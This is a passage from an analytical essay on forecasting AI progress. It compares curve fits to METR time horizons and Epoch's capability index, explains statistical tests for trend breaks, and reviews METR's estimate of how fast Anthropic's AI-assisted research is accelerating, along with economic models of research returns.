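| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | reaches infinity at t₀ |

These names describe the curve in y, which for METR's data is the logarithm of the horizon. The single line therefore means that the horizon grows exponentially, and Epoch's exponential means that the logarithm of the horizon does. In Epoch's hyperbolic curve, the logarithm of the horizon follows b/(t₀ − t), so the horizon rises more steeply near the end than in the usual hyperbola, where the horizon itself follows that formula. A poor result for Epoch's curve would not be evidence against the usual hyperbola.

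None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch also constrained the quadratic and the log-augmented line so they could not bend downwards. The study could therefore detect acceleration, but it did not test whether a saturating curve would have produced better forecasts.

The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each fit had at least four or five data points. For each cutoff, Epoch calculated the root mean square error for the next AI model alone and for all models in the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use six months as the main distance, as a compromise between testing real forecasting and working with a short record.

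Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One used AI models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series. One of these kept the best score flat until the next record, and the other drew a line between records, which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

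The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of faster growth than a single line from 2023 onwards. Fitting reasoning models separately from other models gave the best forecasts across these three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line gave the best forecasts.

To test how stable these rankings were, Epoch repeated the comparison after removing one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the data for the daily series. It included a curve in the "best-performing" set if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repetitions. Several other accelerating curves performed well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

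This set of best curves is probably too small. Removing one of 15 independent observations typically moves an average by only about a quarter of its standard error, so a curve can lose in all 15 repetitions even though it might well have come first in a different sample of AI models. Epoch calls the technique approximate and does not present the set as a confidence interval.

When the study was published, the test periods were long enough for four non-overlapping six-month forecasts on METR's horizons, three each on the ECI and mathematics, and two on WeirdML. Most of these forecasts also came after the same event, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. There is good evidence that growth became faster, especially since a single line has an advantage at the early cutoffs, but much weaker evidence about which accelerating curve to use.

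The reasoning split also had the benefit of hindsight, because Epoch chose it in 2026, after it was clear that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have proposed that curve, and the data up to that date include no reasoning models from which to estimate the second line. The split describes what happened well, but it has a shorter forecasting record than the other curves. Epoch adds that the split does not isolate a cause, because companies also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

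Epoch suggests that WeirdML may differ because it gives AI models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that companies have not recently trained for. Epoch also points out that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A single line could easily have scored best on such a short series even if growth had sped up.

### From six months to 2030

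A curve that forecasts well six months ahead can still be badly wrong about 2030. In the six-model example, the exponential and the logistic with a ceiling of about 33 hours both pass through the point for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Six months later, the exponential gives a horizon of 12.2 hours and the logistic 10.4. If each measurement has an error of half a doubling, separating the two curves would take about 18 AI models released around that date, even with independent errors. On 1 January 2030, the exponential gives about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, while the logistic gives 33.

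The six-month test more easily distinguishes the hyperbola from the exponential, because the hyperbola gives 22 hours after six months, almost twice the exponential's forecast. The test can therefore reject some very steep curves soon after the data end. It can also measure the current growth rate, which matters for any forecast. But success over six months depends little on how the growth rate changes later, which is the main way the hyperbola and the logistic differ from the exponential.

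Relying on a model's past success also means assuming that whatever produced the trend will continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch's index, extends a straight line from late 2025 to October 2028 and projects that the best score will rise by 1.65 units on its scale over that time. The paper calls this a naive extrapolation and mentions that AI could speed up its own development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects more generally that trend extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A six-month test would detect a breakthrough or plateau only if one fell within a test period.

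Growth may already have sped up a second time in late 2025, about a year after reasoning models arrived. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that growth in Anthropic's index scores has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A single straight line for all reasoning models would not have predicted this speed-up, though the estimate covers only one company.

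Forecasts can also fail when people apply them to different kinds of work. According to Naam, the length of real tasks inside OpenAI that its agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is evidence against using METR's trend to forecast real research work, but it doesn't show that the trend failed on METR's own tasks.

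Forecasts published before the outcome avoid hindsight, and the early ones for METR's tasks were too low. METR reports that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after it introduced its measure and the seven-month doubling time, which corresponds to a doubling about every three and a half months. A doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4. On 14 January, Cotra published forecasts of AI's software engineering abilities for the end of 2026. Within weeks, they too seemed "much too conservative" to her.

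### A forecast of a plateau

The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons, with its inflection in June 2025 and a ceiling of roughly four to seven hours, made a prediction that new AI models could contradict within months. Their February 2026 preprint also gives a reason to expect a plateau, which a fitted curve alone does not. They suggest that the apparent exponential came from two successive technologies. Larger models and more data improved basic ability until that became too expensive, and then training in reasoning took over. Their second model is

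h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, b is basic ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are numbers that the fit estimates. The term with r applies only to reasoning models. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves. The fit puts the inflection of basic ability on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon then levels off.

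Ge and colleagues support this idea with a theorem about a product of several S-shaped curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point. Each curve then stops contributing to growth as it passes its own inflection point, and growth ends after the last one. The growth rate in this simplified case can only fall, so the theorem does not explain why METR's doubling time shortened after 2024. The fitted model can explain the shortening because its reasoning term switches on with o1-preview.

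Like Epoch's reasoning split, Ge and colleagues' model attributes the recent growth to the arrival of reasoning models, but it then flattens, while Epoch's split continues in a straight line. The data Ge and colleagues used could not settle which is right. At most seven of their 15 AI models are reasoning models, and all seven came out before the estimated inflection, when a ceiling has little effect on the curve.

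They compared the fits by their mean squared error on the same 15 horizons, which appears to be in squared minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-shaped | results on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of the horizons | 340 |
| Two-part model, splines | results on individual tasks | 512 |
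| Two-part model, exponential | results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve has the lowest error partly because it is the only one fitted to minimise that error. The two-part exponential in the last row becomes an ordinary exponential as γ₂ approaches zero, so it could match METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is still more than eight times as large because it was fitted to task results instead of horizons in minutes. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the shape of AI progress. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this, writing that the curves are not directly comparable, that their own model has more parameters and that the comparison with METR's exponential "is not rigorous".

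### The AI models that came next

The last AI model in Ge and colleagues' data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from 19 November 2025. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes falls within the range of possible ceilings. METR published that figure before the preprint appeared, so they could have used it as a first test. GPT-5.2 followed in December with a horizon of about six hours, judging by Lee's remark that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice as long. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours.

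Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for forecasters who expected trends to level off sooner than they did. He cites a chart by the X user Tenobrus that compares the next AI model with the fitted curve. Alexander accepts that exponential growth must end eventually, but argues that it need not end just when someone fits a curve to it. He thinks anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives AI progress or explain why they reject a default rule for how long trends last.

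Alexander is right that the fitted curve failed, but a single AI model is weak evidence for this. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that model alone does not rule out a ceiling of 7 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are also above 7 hours, which makes the case much stronger, although all these measurements are noisy and share some errors.

The two-part model needs a later test, because Ge and colleagues report that its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Before then, evidence against one is also evidence against the other, and both were probably too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives about three hours in early February 2026, which is below the lower limit for Claude Opus 4.6. The two forecasts separate after July, but by then the best AI models were close to the limit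 of what METR's old tasks could measure. METR's November update added longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026, but progress may still be slower on work that requires judgment.

Ge and colleagues do not appear to have answered Alexander publicly. They had already said that they did not intend a rigorous forecast and considered continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed, and now also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. Their earlier caveats defend the modest claim that a plateau was compatible with the data, but not the claim in the new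 title, which needs evidence that exponential growth is wrong.

### Why a failed ceiling leaves saturation possible

Results from new AI models can refute a ceiling of seven hours, but a ceiling of 70 or 700 hours would have fitted the earlier data about as well. At a horizon of one hour, a logistic curve with a seven-hour ceiling is 0.22 doublings below its initial exponential. With a 70-hour ceiling, it is 0.02 doublings below. Someone who expects saturation can therefore raise the ceiling after each new record and still fit the earlier data.

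Supporters of exponential growth have less freedom to do this. When horizons grew faster than the seven-month doubling time predicted, they could not switch to a four-month doubling time for the whole record, because the steeper line would not fit the early AI models. They had to add a break around 2024 or accept that growth was accelerating. Either change adds parameters to the curve, so the usual penalties apply.

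The remedy is to test the forecasting method as well as its latest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits to early data tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level. If the horizon keeps doubling every 151 days, new AI models will pass such a ceiling about every five months. An expanding-window test would then record nearly five failures in two years, even though each fit looked reasonable at the time. Forecasters should then give little weight to the next ceiling from the same method.

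The historical record contains no plateau, so a curve that keeps rising will usually predict the later data better than a saturating one at every cutoff, whether or not a plateau is near. The test can show that earlier warnings of a plateau came too soon, but not whether a model can correctly predict one.

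## Testing whether the pace of progress has changed

Most of the curves that beat a straight line in Epoch's test allow growth to speed up, but they differ in what they predict next. A single break leads to a new steady rate, while a smooth acceleration implies further speeding up. A forecaster who has established that progress got faster therefore still has to work out which of the two happened.

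### How alike a break and an acceleration look

In the earlier example of 15 AI models over three years, with errors of half a doubling, suppose the doubling time falls from 279 to 104 days exactly halfway through the record. The change in slope is then four times its standard error, so hardly anyone would doubt that the pace had changed.

A quadratic fitted to the same series has a doubling time that shrinks steadily, from more than two years at the start to 83 days at the end. Its misfit χ² is on average only about 1 higher than the broken line's, far below the difference of 3.84 that would count as evidence at the usual 5% level. However, three years after the last model, the quadratic predicts a horizon almost 400 times as long as the broken line does.

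A test for a break therefore also detects smooth acceleration, and vice versa. A significant result from either test means that a single straight line is wrong, but it is very weak evidence about what should replace it.

### A date fixed beforehand

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known break date in 1960. It works as follows:

1. Fit one straight line to the whole series and record the sum of squared errors, S₀.
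2. Fit separate lines to the AI models before and after the date, and record their sums, S₁ and S₂.
3. Calculate

F = [(S₀ − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

where n is the number of AI models and k is the number of parameters in each line, here two. F is large when splitting the series removes much more error than two extra parameters would remove by chance. With 15 models it has to exceed 3.98 at the 5% level, which means that the two lines must cut the squared error by about 42%.

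The separate lines do not have to meet, so either a jump in level or a change in slope can produce a large F. A jump raises every later horizon by the same factor, while a steeper slope widens the gap from the old trend every year. An analyst who gets a large F should therefore estimate the jump and the slope change separately.

Chow's thresholds also assume that errors are independent and have equal variance, so an error shared by several models can produce a significant F statistic even when the pace of progress has not changed.

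A recent break is especially hard to measure. In the 15-model example, if the two lines have to meet, the standard error of the slope change is 0.55 doublings a year for a break in the middle of the record and 1.2 for a break six months before the end. For a break that recent, the pace would have to double, from one doubling every 151 days to one every 76, for the test to detect the change about half the time.

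### Searching for the date

Chow's test is valid only if the break date comes from outside the data, such as 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. An analyst who tests the date where the chart seems to bend has picked the place where random errors look most like a change in pace.

If growth never changed, a test for a change at one date, chosen in advance, gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the analyst instead tries every date in the middle 70% of the record and keeps the one that fits best, the false alarm rate rises to almost 20%, even when the trend lines before and after the date have to meet. Allowing a jump between the lines raises the rate further.

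In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the significance threshold must be when researchers search the data for the date of a change. His method calculates the test statistic for every possible date, leaving out a margin such as 15% at each end, and compares the largest value with the stricter threshold. For two trend lines that meet at the date of the change, the slope change has to be about 2.5 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The stricter threshold reduces the test's power. A test at the right date would detect a real change of two standard errors about half the time, but Andrews's method detects it only about a third of the time.

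Andrews's published thresholds don't apply to trends over time, so simulation is safer for AI data. The analyst generates many series with constant growth, the real release dates and realistic errors. The analyst then runs the same search on each series and counts how often it finds a break as strong as the one in the actual data.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their method finds the dates that minimise the squared error for one break, then two, then three, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. It also gives a confidence interval for each date. But every segment needs enough data to estimate its own line. If each must contain at least five AI models, a record of 15 allows at most two breaks. A smooth acceleration would also tend to show up as a series of small breaks.

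### The change of pace in 2024

METR's doubling time is 196 days measured since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. These periods overlap, and all of them include the fast growth of 2024 and 2025. Even a single increase in the growth rate would make the doubling time fall step by step as the start date moves later, so these figures don't establish a steady acceleration.

The table shows this for two invented histories. Both have AI models spread evenly from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025 and no measurement error. In the first, the doubling time falls once, from 210 to 100 days, at the start of 2024. In the second, growth accelerates steadily.

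| History | Fitted since 2019 | Fitted since 2023 | Fitted since 2024 | Doubling time at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One break | 172 days | 116 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Steady acceleration | 172 days | 116 days | 107 days | 67 days |

Changing the start date does little to tell the two histories apart. METR's figure falls more sharply between 2023 and 2024 than the figure for either history, but the estimate since 2024 is based on less than two years of noisy data.

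Comparing periods that do not overlap is better, although the result still depends heavily on the AI model at the boundary between them. On METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon doubled every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then every 113 days up to Claude Opus 4.5. If METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were half a doubling too low, the true doubling times would be 155 and 143 days, and the speed-up would almost disappear. If the estimate were half a doubling too high, they would be 198 and 94 days.

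A second measure points to a change at about the same time. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, reports that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. If five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the doubling time fell from about 230 days to about 120. This is much the same change as in METR's series, and together with Epoch's forecasting test it makes a single constant rate since 2023 hard to defend.

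The date of the break is less certain. Korenblit's two-line fit to METR's task results also puts it in early 2024, several months before o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models that supposedly caused it. One explanation is that a fit whose two lines have to meet will place the break too early if the level also jumped. A jump of about 3 ECI points in September 2024, followed by the faster rate, would put the meeting point around April, even if nothing had changed before September. Epoch did find such a jump when it fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models.

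Estimates of the size of the break vary more. Korenblit's slopes of 0.41 and 3.14 differ by a factor of almost eight, compared with 1.9 for the ECI. Korenblit's ratio is unstable because the earlier slope is so small. If that slope were really 0.7, the factor would be about 4.5, and if it were 0.1, about 31. Korenblit's single line also fitted almost as well, so the factor of eight is no basis for a forecast.

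Growth can also appear to change pace when only the mix of companies has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and finds growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it was growing. A series of frontier records can likewise speed up when a faster-growing company starts setting the records in place of a slower-growing one. Fitting a trend to each company separately shows whether any of them changed pace.

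### The slope ratio at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 led to a second argument about a break. The model scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic estimated how much steeper the trend had become for different break dates, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes two of these estimates.

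| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Almost all the difference comes from the length of time after the break. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. If that gap built up over the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the rate rose by about 16 points a year. If it built up over only the last 61 days, after Opus 4.6, the rate rose by about 35. If it appeared all at once with Mythos Preview, the trend jumped, and one model is not enough to estimate the slope after the jump.

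A forecaster could get almost any acceleration by choosing the date. Forecasting AI Futures took a ratio of about 3, near the middle of the range, and converted it into a time horizon that doubles every month. At that rate, by the end of 2026 the horizon would reach tasks that take a person more than five years. The article presents the calculation as a hypothetical and treats the jump as probably an outlier.

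Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about 1 point above the old trend. This is consistent with Mythos having scored higher because it was a larger kind of model, while Anthropic kept improving models of a given size at the same rate. But Opus 4.7 did not set a record, and Anthropic had little time to use Mythos in developing it. Anthropic also attributed the advances it could identify behind Mythos to human research, which is a reason not to treat the jump as the start of AI speeding up its own development.

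### What METR found at Anthropic

Seven months later, METR had enough data to measure a slope. Its assessment of 5 November 2026 followed 11 weeks of access to Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

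METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it thinks progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR had reason to expect a smaller speed-up, since diminishing returns and the dependence on compute make a large one difficult. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

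Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. The choice of method therefore adds at least as much uncertainty as the noise in the scores, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. If METR chose October 2025 after looking at the scores, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also too narrow, because it doesn't account for the search for that date.

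When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's series is the better guide. Neither explanation supports applying the 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

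METR, which could check Anthropic's compute figures directly, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but compute that grows at a steady percentage would normally produce a steady rise in the index, so the rise steepens only if compute starts to grow faster or something else changes. Other kinds of spending remain possible causes. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long.

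METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. If the total speed-up is 1.9-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's additional help has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. That factor is relative to a period when Anthropic was already using some AI, so the factor relative to no AI would be higher.

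There is little public evidence for the 80%. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews. METR finds them hard to interpret, and they are far larger than the measured change in pace.

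Anthropic redacted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

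METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, because Anthropic is automating more of its research, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact. It may be too high if non-AI causes mattered more than METR thinks. Progress may also have sped up only on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, a possibility that Chan and Huamani also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

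The last reason is that progress may have been unusually slow during the baseline period of 2023 to 2025. If a more typical rate were 25% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5 without any change in the recent scores. A longer baseline would help, but it would include more of the period before reasoning models, when progress was slower for a different reason.

Small errors like this matter because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to a specific ratio. It plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR derived 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. No analysis of scores this noisy can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review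 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### One jump or a new slope

The public record does not settle whether Anthropic's pace of progress changed after Mythos. Zvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate, although he is sceptical of that view. He thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump.

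A rough calculation shows why these models matter. The table compares two accounts of Anthropic's scores, in AECI points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. In the first, Mythos added a one-time 5.8 points and the old rate continued. In the second, the rate rose to 1.9 times the old one on 1 October 2025.

| Date | One jump at Mythos | New slope from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
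| 1 July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

On the day of the Mythos announcement, the two accounts differ by half a point, too little for anyone to tell them apart using that score. The difference becomes large enough to see only over the following months, when three of METR's unreleased models finished training (in July, August–September and September–October).

However, dating the unreleased models by the end of training and public ones by their release would exaggerate the slope. At the old rate of progress, a two-month difference would make the unreleased models look about 2.3 points better, which would explain only roughly a third of the gap between the two accounts in October.

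The two accounts can both be partly right. For example, dprkay's trend line has both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one. This puts the growth rate for the coming years about a seventh lower than a ratio of 1.9 would. The public models are compatible with a single jump, and the best evidence for a new slope comes from a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

### From a break to a forecast

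A well-supported break justifies a claim about the recent rate of progress, but it gives no reason to expect another break. Someone who accepts METR's estimate should base a forecast for the next few months on growth since October 2025 rather than on an average that includes the slower years, and should allow for the uncertainty of the ratio.

The ECI sped up about 1.9-fold in April 2024, and Anthropic's index sped up about 1.9-fold in October 2025. A forecast that the pace will nearly double again in April 2027 would rest on a single 18-month interval between changes in two different series, one of which covers only one company. If the first change came from reasoning models and the second from AI labour, they are not part of a common pattern that could repeat.

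Progress after the break depends on what caused the break. A larger class of models would raise the level once, and a temporary increase in some input would raise the rate only while the increase lasted. AI labour could keep raising the rate if nothing else limits progress. METR sees a significant risk of faster acceleration because it found neither strong diminishing returns nor a serious bottleneck for the next 12 months. But it revised its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it is not confident that it found them all.

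## Adding evidence about what drives progress

A series of capability scores leaves out the research effort behind them, which has grown enormously. Many mechanism models account for that effort with an equation from the economics of innovation.

### The research-input equation

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. When A doubles, half the compute is enough to train an equally capable system. Let L be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

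growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much a larger effort helps. Economists usually assume it is no higher than 1, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, a company has to quadruple its research effort to double its growth rate. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 and a constant research effort, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. Ord traces the equation to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones.

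Suppose the research input grows at a steady rate n. This pushes the growth rate of A up by a proportion λn per year, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down by β times the growth rate itself. The two effects cancel when A grows at the rate

g = (λ/β) · n = r · n

where r = λ/β is the return to research. (This r is not the exponent in the formula for hyperbolic growth, although the two exceed 1 in the same cases.) If A grows more slowly than rn, its growth speeds up, and if it grows faster, its growth slows down. After a while the record looks exponential whatever the value of r.

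To estimate r, an analyst also needs to know how fast the inputs grew. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. Then r is 1.6 if the research input doubled every year (a growth rate of 0.7) and 0.85 if it grew 3.7-fold (a rate of 1.3).

The difference matters once AI supplies the labour. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so with compute fixed, L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each gain in efficiency speeds up the next if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, the work gets harder faster than the extra labour can offset, and progress slows.

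The table shows the pace two years after AI takes over all research, if efficiency was tripling every year until then and compute stays fixed.

| λ | r = 1.6 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225-fold a year, infinite after 2.5 years | 2.2-fold a year |
| 0.5 | 6.2-fold a year, infinite after 5 years | 2.5-fold a year |

All four cases have exactly the same past. A record of steady growth in both efficiency and inputs would give r, which separates the two columns but not the two rows, since many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio. To estimate λ by itself, an analyst needs to see how quickly progress responded when the growth of inputs changed.

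### Estimates of the return to research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. It cites work on the history of software and AI algorithms by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025). Both groups found that past gains do not make new ones easy enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves. In the equation, this means that β is above zero, so a research team of constant size would make slower and slower progress. Economists have found the same in industries from farming to semiconductors. The result rules out a runaway process with a fixed number of human researchers, but it does not show whether r is above or below 1.

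Cunningham and colleagues calculate r using the ratio from the worked example, the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of inputs, but estimates of both vary widely. For pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale, while Ho and colleagues estimate threefold. For the whole process of building a model, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, and a 2026 estimate by Ho is tenfold.

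Research input combines people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the two, weighting each by its share of spending. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. With that share and 2.5-fold staff growth, research input grows at a log rate of about 1.10 a year, which gives the following values of r.

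| What the estimate of efficiency covers | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, overall | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.09 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and one is almost exactly 1. The input figures are rough too, because total staff includes salespeople and the cost of training one model is not the same as a research budget. The gap between the first two rows is a further problem for forecasts in which AI labour improves software without more compute. If efficiency gains are larger at larger scale, some past progress depended on growing compute, and r would be lower without that growth.

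The research input is also changing as AI agents do more of the work. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had no data on how much compute companies use to run AI as a researcher. OpenAI has since published some. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the daily work its agents do per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the start of that elevenfold rise to May. If such agents took up a tenth of research spending, they would raise the growth of the research input from 1.10 to about 1.6 a year, and a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of 0.7 instead of 1. This calculation cannot give a new estimate of r, because the formula holds for steady growth and the rise was a five-month surge.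 But it does mean that faster progress in 2026 could come from a much larger research effort with poor returns.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

AI researchers, like human ones, need compute for their experiments. How much a shortage of compute would hold them back depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other, but when σ is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

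The next table assumes that labour and compute are equally important at the start and that compute then stays fixed.

| σ | Research output with ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could at most double the output, so no value of r would produce an explosion without more chips.

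Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. They fitted two versions of their model to the same data. Labour and compute were substitutes in the first version but complements in the second, which allowed for the growing size of frontier models. Size matters because experiments on small models may reveal little about large ones. The number of chips the companies had for experiments grew enormously, but the number of experiments they could run near the size of the best current model grew far less. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The choice between the two versions depends on how far researchers can rely on small experiments, which nobody knows yet.

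Some forecasters settle on σ = 1 as a compromise. Kwa, giving his own view rather than METR's, uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up research by only 46%, and doubling the speed of research requires a 3.5-fold increase in their productivity.

Kwa applied this to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive, and research 1.77 times as fast. The result hardly depends on whether coding and other work are substitutes, but depends much more on whether a line of code is as useful as it was before AI. In an earlier METR experiment,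 developers with AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task. After correcting for this and for AI helping less with important code, Kwa finds that researchers are 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive, which makes research 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. His central estimate is that they are 2.5 times as productive, which makes research about 1.66 times as fast. People may also write code that contributes little because AI has made writing it easy and fun.

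### How strong the feedback is

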